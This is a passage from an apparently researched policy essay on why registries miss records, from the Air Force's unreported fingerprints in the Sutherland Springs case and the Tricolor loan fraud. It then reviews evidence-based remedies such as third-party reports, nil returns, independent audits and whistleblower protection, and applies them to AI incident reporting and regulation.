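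After examining the detectives' office, the inspectors concluded that there was no valid reason why Kelley's fingerprints stayed in the file. Working conditions there were difficult. Five people had led the office in about four months, four of its nine agents were on probation, and some did not know when fingerprints had to go to the FBI. But these conditions cannot fully explain the failure, because the same office sent in the fingerprints of 39 of the 49 suspects it had to report between January 2011 and February 2013.

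### How many other records the services had not sent

When the shooting happened, the inspectors were already running a wider completeness test. They asked military lawyers for everyone whom a court-martial had convicted of a reportable offence in 2015 and 2016, then looked for each person in the FBI's database. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Fingerprint Card and Final Disposition Report Submissions by Military Service* (2017) gives the results:

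| Who investigated | Convictions | Fingerprints missing | Final record missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army detectives | 768 | 21% | 34% |
| Army police | 180 | 57% | 67% |
| Navy detectives | 631 | 25% | 32% |
| Navy police | 51 | 75% | 78% |
| Air Force detectives | 588 | 2% | 2% |
| Air Force police | 155 | 60% | 60% |
| Marine Corps, both | 129 | 29% | 36% |
| All | 2,502 | 24% | 31% |

The Air Force did best overall, with 14% of fingerprints and 14% of final records missing. The Army was missing 28% of fingerprints and 41% of final records, and the Navy was missing 29% of fingerprints and 36% of final records. The difference between detectives and police was much larger than the difference between services. In the three services that have separate police and detectives, police had failed to send 61% of fingerprints, while detectives had failed to send 17%.

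Military police generally handle lesser crimes, so the less serious cases were more likely to be missing here, whereas selective omission usually leaves out the more serious ones. That is not very reassuring, because military police handle simple assaults, and even a minor conviction for domestic violence bars a person from buying a gun. Some other reportable convictions do not, so not all of the 601 people without fingerprints on file were barred from buying one.

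At least 179 people had fingerprints on file but no final record. A search for one of them can turn up an arrest with no outcome, which NICS staff then have to research, and they do not always finish in time. In 2015 the FBI knew its information on a man's arrest was incomplete and was still looking for the details when a three-day limit ran out and a dealer in South Carolina could legally sell him a pistol. He killed nine people at a church in Charleston. According to The Texas Tribune (2023), the government later agreed to pay $88 million to settle claims over errors in that check.

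The Pentagon had known about the gaps in its fingerprint reporting for 20 years. A 1997 audit found that the Army and Navy had failed to send more than 80% of the required fingerprints, and the Air Force 38%. In February 2015, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Department of Defense Compliance with Criminal History Data* found that 28% of 1,102 convictions in the Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps had no fingerprints on file. The same three services lacked 22% in 2015 and 2016, only a small improvement.

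The 2015 audit covered convictions only up to 31 October 2012, and Kelley was convicted seven days later. When the inspectors found records missing, they told the services to submit them. If the audit had covered one more week, the Air Force might have found Kelley's fingerprint cards in its archive before he bought the last three of his four guns.

### What the audits found after the shooting

The next full audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Law Enforcement Organization Submissions of Criminal History Information* (2020), checked 912 people convicted between January 2015 and February 2018 and found that the FBI had fingerprints and a final record for every one.

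However, the inspectors had picked only people whose sentence included a dishonourable discharge or a dismissal, which usually follow serious crimes. Kelley left with a bad conduct discharge, a lesser penalty, so the sample would not have included a case like his. It would also have missed most of the cases that the services had neglected. Police had investigated only 36 (4%) of the 886 people in the sample whom the services also had to report under gun law, whereas at least 15% of the convictions in the 2017 count were police cases.

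The period also overlaps with the years for which the previous audit had found 24% of fingerprints missing, and by 2020 the services had had time to send the old records. The audit therefore cannot show how many they would have sent without a reminder. The inspectors said they could not tell whether the new procedures had raised the rate, because the services had introduced some of these procedures after the audit began. The Navy's police still had no training or supervision for the task.

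The DoD Office of Inspector General's 2019 *Evaluation of Military Services’ Law Enforcement Responses* started from 219 incidents of domestic violence. In 180 of them (82%), the services had not consistently sent criminal history data to the FBI and two military bodies that should also have received it. That is a stricter test than looking for a record in one database, so the 82% is not comparable with the 24%, but the sample does cover the type of offence for which Kelley had gone to prison.

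After the shooting, the Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), told Congress that it had failed to report 13 of 80 people with court-martial convictions since 2012 and had corrected this. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *United States Coast Guard's Reporting of Uniform Code of Military Justice Violations* (2019) then also checked the other grounds for refusing a gun buyer, such as illegal drug use. It identified 210 people who should have been in NICS, 16 of whom the Coast Guard had not entered. Fifteen of the 16 were drug cases. The Coast Guard's answer to Congress had covered only convictions, but a reader could easily have taken it to cover everyone barred by law from buying a gun.

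The true number may be higher than 16, because the inspectors had no reliable list to start from. NICS had records of 15 people whom the Coast Guard had dismissed or dishonourably discharged. Eight of them were missing from the Coast Guard's database of court cases, so anyone who used that database to test NICS would not have looked for them.

### Who paid for the missing record

Survivors and relatives sued the government, and in July 2021 a federal judge found it 60% responsible for the Sutherland Springs shooting. According to *Holcombe v. United States* (W.D. Tex. 2021), the reporting law alone did not give them a claim, because Texas law has no equivalent duty. They went to trial on claims that the government had taken on the job of running the checks and collecting the records but done it carelessly, and that it had supervised its detectives badly.

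The judge rejected the government's argument that Kelley would have found guns some other way. He found it "more likely than not" that a proper report would have deterred Kelley from the attack, according to a passage of the ruling quoted in CBN's *Judge*. That is the civil standard of proof, which requires only a probability above one half. The judge later ordered the government to pay more than $230 million. The government appealed, then agreed in 2023 to settle for $144.5 million, subject to court approval, as The Texas Tribune reports.

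Survivors also sued the shop that had sold Kelley one of the guns. The Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Government Faces Massive Civil Liability for Sutherland Springs Mass Shooting* (2022) notes that the Texas Supreme Court stopped that case because a federal law protects gun sellers from such claims. Sanctions law, by contrast, penalises the firm that relied on an incomplete search. Making the reporting body pay puts the cost on the party that could have filled the gap most cheaply. But the Air Force faced that cost only after a massacre. The services owed no damages for a missing record that had hurt nobody, so they had little financial reason to look for missing records before the shooting.

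### Car loans that more than one lender relied on

Nobody in the Air Force gained anything by leaving Kelley's fingerprints in a file. But prosecutors say executives at Tricolor, a Texas company that sold used cars on credit, hid information to protect its funding.

Tricolor's customers mostly had poor credit histories. The company lent them money to buy cars and borrowed from banks and investors, using the customers' loans as security. Tricolor gave each lender lists of the loans that backed that lender's money. If Tricolor failed, the lender expected to collect the payments on those loans.

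In December 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Tricolor's founder and another executive with fraud, and two more executives pleaded guilty. According to the prosecutors, Tricolor had pledged the same loans to more than one lender and altered the data on nearly worthless loans to make them look acceptable. By August 2025 it had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral but had only about $1.4 billion, so more than a third of the pledged collateral did not exist.

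The missing entry was the other lender's claim. Suppose two lenders each have a list of 1,000 loans, and 300 loans are on both. The first lender picks 50 from its own list and finds a real car, a real customer and regular payments every time. It could check all 1,000 and still not learn that 300 are also on the other lender's list, because it has never seen that list. Lenders in the United States can file public notices of their claims, but a notice may describe the collateral in general terms without naming each loan.

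The scheme collapsed in August 2025, when lenders began asking about oddities in the loan data. Tricolor filed for bankruptcy in September. JPMorgan Chase, which had far more resources for checking borrowers than most lenders, wrote off about $170 million.

### A death under the wrong number

The US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement benefits, keeps a record of deaths. It uses the record to stop payments, and other agencies, banks and pension funds use versions of it to detect people who claim in a dead person's name. The agency relies on relatives, funeral homes and state offices to report deaths.

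When Irene Prusik died in Brooklyn in 2003, her son, Thomas Prusik-Parkin, gave the funeral home a false Social Security number and date of birth for her. Her death was therefore not recorded under her real number, and the agencies that paid her benefits and a housing subsidy relied on a record in which she was still alive. For about six years he collected these payments, together worth more than $100,000, and sometimes dressed as her to deal with officials.

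He was in a dispute, under his mother's name, with the new owner of her house. Prosecutors who looked into it found that she was dead, and a jury convicted him in 2012. Her death certificate and grave had existed all along, but a search under her real number would not have led to either.

Most gaps in the death record have a more ordinary cause. In 2015 the agency's inspector general reported that its files had no date of death for about 6.5 million people aged 112 or over, though only 35 people of that age were known to be alive anywhere. Most had probably died long before electronic reporting. Very few were receiving benefits, so the gap cost the pension system little. It mattered more to others who relied on Social Security numbers. Between 2008 and 2011, employers ran about 4,000 checks on job applicants using numbers that belonged to people in this group.

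### Neglect and profit

Gaps caused by neglect call for different checks than gaps caused by fraud. The military services kept good evidence of their own failures. Courts-martial left lists of convictions, and Kelley's fingerprint cards stayed in the archive. An auditor with access to both the services' records and the registry could measure the gap. Auditors had done so twice before the shooting, but the services did too little about the results.

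Prusik-Parkin and Tricolor supplied the information that others used to check them. Reminders or better training would not have helped, because they left out facts on purpose. Exposing the omissions took a source they did not control, such as a grave or another lender's list. Fraud also makes omissions selective, because a borrower who pledges the same loan twice hides the fact that would make a lender refuse.

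Neglect and lying can combine. The Air Force's neglect left Kelley out of the database, and his lie on the purchase form removed the other warning a dealer might have had. An AI incident database could fail in the same way if a hospital neglected to report a misread X-ray and the vendor then told the next buyer that it knew of no incidents.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Inquiries like these can trace the steps from the first omission to the harm, which a count of missing records cannot do. The inspectors could show that a supervisor had certified a report nobody sent, and that four dealers' searches then came back clean. But investigators took up the Kelley, Tricolor and Prusik-Parkin cases because something had already gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often a missing entry does damage.

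The audit of 2015 and 2016 found 601 people without fingerprints on file, but it did not track which of them tried to buy a gun. One massacre is not enough to show whether one missing record in several hundred leads to deaths, or one in many thousands. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to identify everyone whose record was missing, count how many passed a background check they should have failed, and compare the later crimes of those who passed with those of similar people whom dealers turned away.

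Hindsight can also make ordinary conditions look like causes. The inspectors examined the detectives' office at Kelley's base closely because of what he did, and found high turnover and inexperienced agents. Offices that sent in every record may have had the same problems. Without a comparison to such offices, the inquiry provides much stronger evidence that supervisors failed to open the paper file than that staffing problems caused records to go unreported.

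Fraud cases, like OFAC's settlements, also cover only what someone discovered. Prusik-Parkin drew attention to himself by fighting over a house. A son who gave the same false number and quietly cashed the cheques would probably have left no court file.

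## Which remedies have been shown to work

The funeral home that buried Irene Prusik had only the Social Security number her son supplied, so involving a second organisation did not expose his lie. An employer that reports a worker's wages to the tax office is a better check because it takes the figure from its own payroll. Tax offices have long relied on such second reports, and a large Danish experiment shows how much difference they can make.

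### Reports from a second party

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax office thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. Auditors compared what each audited person had declared with what they could find. The next year, the office sent letters warning randomly chosen taxpayers that they had either a 100% or a 50% chance of being audited.

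| Kind of income | Share of all income | Share that taxpayers left out |
|---|---|---|
| Also reported by an employer, bank or other third party | About 95% | About 0.3% |
| Reported only by the taxpayer | About 5% | About 40% |

The letters led people to declare more of the income that only they reported. They had no effect on income that others also reported, almost all of which was already declared.

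The experiment assigned audits and letters at random, but not second reports. Income that only the taxpayer reports is also more often paid in cash, so second reports may not explain the whole gap. And auditors could count only the income they could trace. If an employer and a worker agree on cash wages and neither reports them, the audit may miss them too. Even so, the gap is more than a hundredfold, and second reports probably explain most of it.

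Applied to AI, two parties to the same event would each report it, and a regulator would compare the reports:

| Event | First report | Second report | What a mismatch could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run above the EU threshold | The developer | The cloud company that rented out the chips | A model that nobody notified |
| A sale of 5,000 AI chips | The seller | The buyer | A resale, or chips that never arrived |
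| A purchase of hiring software | The vendor | The employer | A system missing from the EU database |

The EU already has part of what the last row describes, but only where the employer is a public body. For the first row, the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

Cloud companies already measure use to bill customers, so reporting the largest ones should take little extra work. But a cloud company gains nothing by reporting a customer and might lose its business, whereas an employer has a reason to report wages in full because it can deduct them from its taxable profit. A reporting duty for cloud companies would therefore need a penalty. Customers could also split a training run between several providers, so the regulator would have to add up the use each provider reported.

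A developer that trains models in its own data centres has no cloud company to report on it, much as a self-employed plumber has no employer to do so. Google also designs its own AI chips, so the second report would have to come from the company that manufactures the chips or the utility that supplies the power, and neither knows what the chips are computing.

### Nil returns in practice

British paediatricians have used nil returns since 1986. Each month the British Paediatric Surveillance Unit sends them a list of rare conditions, and they report any cases they have seen or tick a box for "nothing to report". Because doctors are asked to reply even when they have seen no cases, the unit can tell who has not replied and follow up. In most years, more than 90% of the requests get an answer.

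That response rate shows that busy professionals will file nil returns if the form is short, but not that the returns are accurate. No trial appears to have compared a reporting scheme with and without nil returns.

The missing military records led to a similar remedy. Under the Fix NICS Act of 2018, US federal agencies must certify twice a year whether they are sending the FBI the records it needs for gun checks, and political appointees at an agency that falls short can lose their bonuses. A certificate alone may not be enough, since a supervisor also signed one in Devin Kelley's case.

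California could easily add nil returns to its AI law. SB 53 already requires the largest developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they agree on another schedule. In the same filing, developers could report how many critical safety incidents they had found, even if there were none, and how they had searched. The office could then publish a line such as "11 of 12 developers answered, and nine reported no incidents" without disclosing any details.

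Ticking the box would take minutes, and most of the cost would lie in the search.

### Auditors who look for missing entries

The Danish experiment also gives randomised evidence for audits. Taxpayers the tax office had audited declared more self-reported income the following year than those it had not. The US military's fingerprint records improved only slightly after their first audit. One plausible reason for the difference is that Danish taxpayers have to pay any unpaid tax an auditor finds, while a military service that had failed to send a fingerprint card owed nothing.

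Who pays the auditor also matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors falsely reported far fewer factories as meeting the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment made several changes at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

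An auditor could test whether an AI developer's incident log is complete by picking reportable events from records the incident team doesn't control, such as security alerts, customer complaints, cloud bills and legal settlements, and looking for them in the log. If all *n* events are there, the auditor can be 95% confident that the log is missing at most about 3/*n* of such events, or 5% when *n* is 60. Serious incidents are too rare to provide a sample that large. If the auditor finds eight and all eight are in the log, up to 31% of serious incidents could still be missing at the same confidence level. The test works better on near misses, which are more common.

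Several recent AI laws and proposals provide for outside checks:

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed on 6 July 2026 | Yearly independent audits |
| White House accord with six companies | Voluntary | An external auditor, hired by 31 December |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Independent verification organisations, and approval before release |
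| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

The Illinois law covers large AI companies, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Edinger (2026), in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, says the audits cover safety practices for frontier models. Such an audit can easily check only the incidents a company has logged. The company may have a sound written procedure for reporting incidents and follow it for every incident in its log, while other incidents are never logged.

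The federal accord leaves more undecided. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX set a date for hiring auditors but none for finishing the audits. Each company hires its own auditor, the arrangement that produced false results in Gujarat.

In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups urged the leaders of the US Senate to make AI audits mandatory and independent. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), argues that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, considers mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The two positions are compatible if audits test whether a company's disclosures are complete without prescribing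 technical rules.

One of 11 AI bills that cleared congressional committees in the summer would have required both incident reports and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three federal proposals in the table, but note that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Its resident evaluators would not depend on the company for their fees and would see records that an outside auditor has to request, but they may grow close to the company's staff after working there for years.

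### Telling users what a registry lacks

The US Census Bureau tests the completeness of its own count and publishes the results. After the 2020 census, it surveyed a separate sample of households and checked whether each person in them appeared in the census. The net undercount for the whole population was 0.24%, too small to distinguish from zero. But the census undercounted Hispanic residents by 4.99% and Black residents by 3.30%, and overcounted non-Hispanic white residents by 1.64%.

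Publishers of an official list can report estimates of how complete it is for each group. But publishing these estimates does not add the missing entries, and the government still used uncorrected census counts to divide seats in the House of Representatives.

The AI Incident Database could do something similar on a small scale. If its editors compared it with fault logs from ten hospitals, they could publish "1 of 8 radiology failures found, ten volunteer hospitals, 2026" next to the search box. This would mislead buyers less than a single percentage, because they could see how little evidence there is. Most of the work would be persuading the hospitals to share their logs.

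When nobody has estimated a registry's coverage, its search page could say "Not found, coverage unknown" instead of "No results". This would cost almost nothing, but nobody seems to have tested it with people who use registries for their work. The closest evidence is the headline experiment, in which adding a "TRUE" stamp removed the extra trust in unstamped headlines. However, a buyer who sees "coverage unknown" after every search may soon stop reading it.

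A registry could test the wording by showing each message to a random half of the users whose searches find nothing, then asking them a few weeks later whether they had made any further checks. The registry should also include the message in the data it sends to other programs. Otherwise, people who use those programs may not see it, just as scanner users seldom see the NVD's "Not Scheduled" mark.

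### Refusing whatever is unregistered

Medical journals have tried refusing unregistered work on a large scale. Drug companies used to publish trials that favoured their products and withhold others, so doctors searching the literature got too favourable a view of the drugs. In 2004 the editors of leading journals announced that they would not publish a clinical trial unless its researchers had entered it in a public register. From July 2005, researchers had to register new trials before the first patient joined. They had until September to register trials already under way.

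Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) found that the number of entries in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register, rose 73% in five months, from 13,153 in May 2005 to 22,714 in October. There was no control group, but the rise coincided so closely with the deadline that the deadline probably caused most of it.

Editors did not always follow their rule of refusing unregistered trials. Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009) examined 323 trials published in 2008. Researchers had properly registered 46% of them, meaning before the trial ended and with the main outcome clearly stated, while 28% were not registered at all. Among the properly registered trials, 31% reported a different main outcome from the one in the register. So refusing unregistered trials increased coverage a great deal, but some editors failed to look up the trial and others failed to read the entry.

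This evidence also does not cover trials that a company never intends to publish, since a journal's refusal would not deter that company. The same applies to AI models that their makers keep for internal use.

Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, a public authority that finds that a high-risk system it plans to use is missing from the EU database must not use it, and must tell the provider or distributor. A vendor that forgot to register would learn of the omission from a customer and could lose a sale. The rule depends on an official recognising the system as high-risk, because a system may also be missing because it didn't need to be registered. The rule does not bind private buyers, so a supermarket chain may still use an unregistered hiring program.

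Congress could go further with the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues point out that this amounts to licensing. Refusal would do more harm here than in medical publishing, because a delay in the approving office would hold up safe models along with dangerous ones.

### Protecting and paying people who report

Aviation offers before-and-after evidence on the effect of making reports less risky to file. Until 2001, Danish pilots who reported a safety problem risked prosecution or seeing the report in the newspapers. A law that took effect in August 2001 made reporting compulsory, prohibited the authorities from disclosing reports, and barred prosecution based on them. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) states that reports of operational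 problems rose by more than 75%. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. Roughly 870 of them concerned air traffic control, including many of a type nobody had reported before.

Reporting had fallen a few years earlier. According to Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*, a freedom of information request forced the authority to reveal the contents of reports in 1997. Airlines complained, accident investigators stopped passing on extra information, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. Moxon reports that after a near-collision at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1998, prosecutors brought a case against three air traffic controllers. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them, and controllers then filed 50% fewer incident reports.

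| Episode | What changed | Reports afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1997 | The authority had to reveal the contents of reports | Down by half |
| Netherlands, after 1998 | Controllers faced prosecution | Down by half |
| Denmark, 2001 | Reporting became compulsory, confidential and safe from prosecution | Up by more than 75% |

None of these episodes had a control group, and the Danish law changed three things at once. Its success may also look larger than it was, because much of the increase may have been a recovery. If reports had stayed at half their 1996 level until 2001, a 75% rise would have taken them to only 88% of that level. Still, all three episodes are consistent with people reporting less when they fear the consequences. The effect also lasted, since Denmark averaged about 3,700 reports a year up to March 2007.

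The reports were useful even though nobody knew what share of events they covered. Many described aircraft or vehicles that had nearly strayed onto a runway in use, and the authority started a campaign against this in autumn 2002. Reported cases in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, perhaps because the campaign encouraged reporting, then fell to nine in 2006. Since the total number of reports held steady, at least part of that fall was probably due to fewer incidents.

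Danish pilots report to an authority that cannot use their reports against them, but AI engineers normally report to their employer, which decides whether to tell the government. Whistleblower laws try to protect engineers who go directly to the government.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI gave way after press coverage. California's SB 53 protects safety disclosures only if the danger is catastrophic, with more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, adds that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. SB 53 would probably not protect an engineer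 who knew that X-ray software had missed several collapsed lungs and that the vendor had hidden this.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, would protect disclosures about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law had been broken. In June 2026, two senators proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the lower threshold should bring in more reports, but they base this on how earlier whistleblower laws developed rather than on a measured effect on reporting.

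The evidence is better for paying people who report wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where those who report fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

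A similar reward might be too small to persuade an AI engineer. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and 30% of that is $300,000, far less than the shares Kokotajlo stood to lose. Lawmakers would have to raise the fines or fund the rewards another way.

### Objections to closing the gaps

*Honest companies would bear most of the burden.* This is plainly true of nil returns. If 1,900 of 2,000 developers have had no incident, they will file at least 95% of the forms, and a developer that intends to lie will spend less time looking for incidents than one that wants to be accurate. Second reports avoid much of the problem. The Danish tax office sends taxpayers a form already filled in with figures from employers and banks, so those with simple finances have little to do. An AI regulator could send a developer the computing use that its cloud providers had reported and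 ask it to confirm or correct the figures. Requiring nil returns only from the few developers of the most powerful models would also keep the total burden low.

*Publishing a gap may guide evaders.* Vendors could learn where to hide from a coverage table showing that a register misses 90% of systems bought through foreign resellers. But vendors who evade on purpose probably know this already, while buyers usually don't. The Danish letters suggest that publicity helps the authorities when the stated risk is high, since people declared more after reading that their chance of an audit was 50% or 100%. A letter announcing a 1% chance might well have had the opposite effect, although the experiment did not try one. A registry could therefore publish its coverage for each type of product, which buyers need, and not disclose how few inspectors it has. No experiment appears to have tested whether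 coverage figures change evaders' behaviour.

*Some secrecy is legitimate.* The Danish and Dutch episodes are strong evidence for this, since reports halved when reporters lost their protection. But the hospital's buyer cannot search a confidential registry, so Denmark publishes a yearly analysis with the names removed.

The Danish secrecy rules were also narrow. In 2003, Denmark defined a reportable occurrence as one that had not resulted in an accident or an official "incident", so the secrecy applied to near misses. California, by contrast, keeps reports of the most serious events confidential. Aviation's experience is therefore a good argument for a confidential channel for AI near misses, but a weak one for keeping fatal incidents secret. Companies might still report fewer deaths if reports became public, but a death is harder to conceal than a near miss, and a court or coroner may record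 it anyway.

A partial registry is often better than none, provided that its coverage exceeds the break-even level at which searching it makes up for the checks it replaces. Its value also depends on how it is used. An aviation authority needs only a few dozen reports to discover that pilots keep straying onto the same runway, but it would need nearly all of them to establish that a particular aircraft had never done so. Similarly, the AI Incident Database may already be good enough for an engineer who wants to learn how medical software fails, but far from good enough for a buyer who wants to write "no known incidents" in a procurement file.
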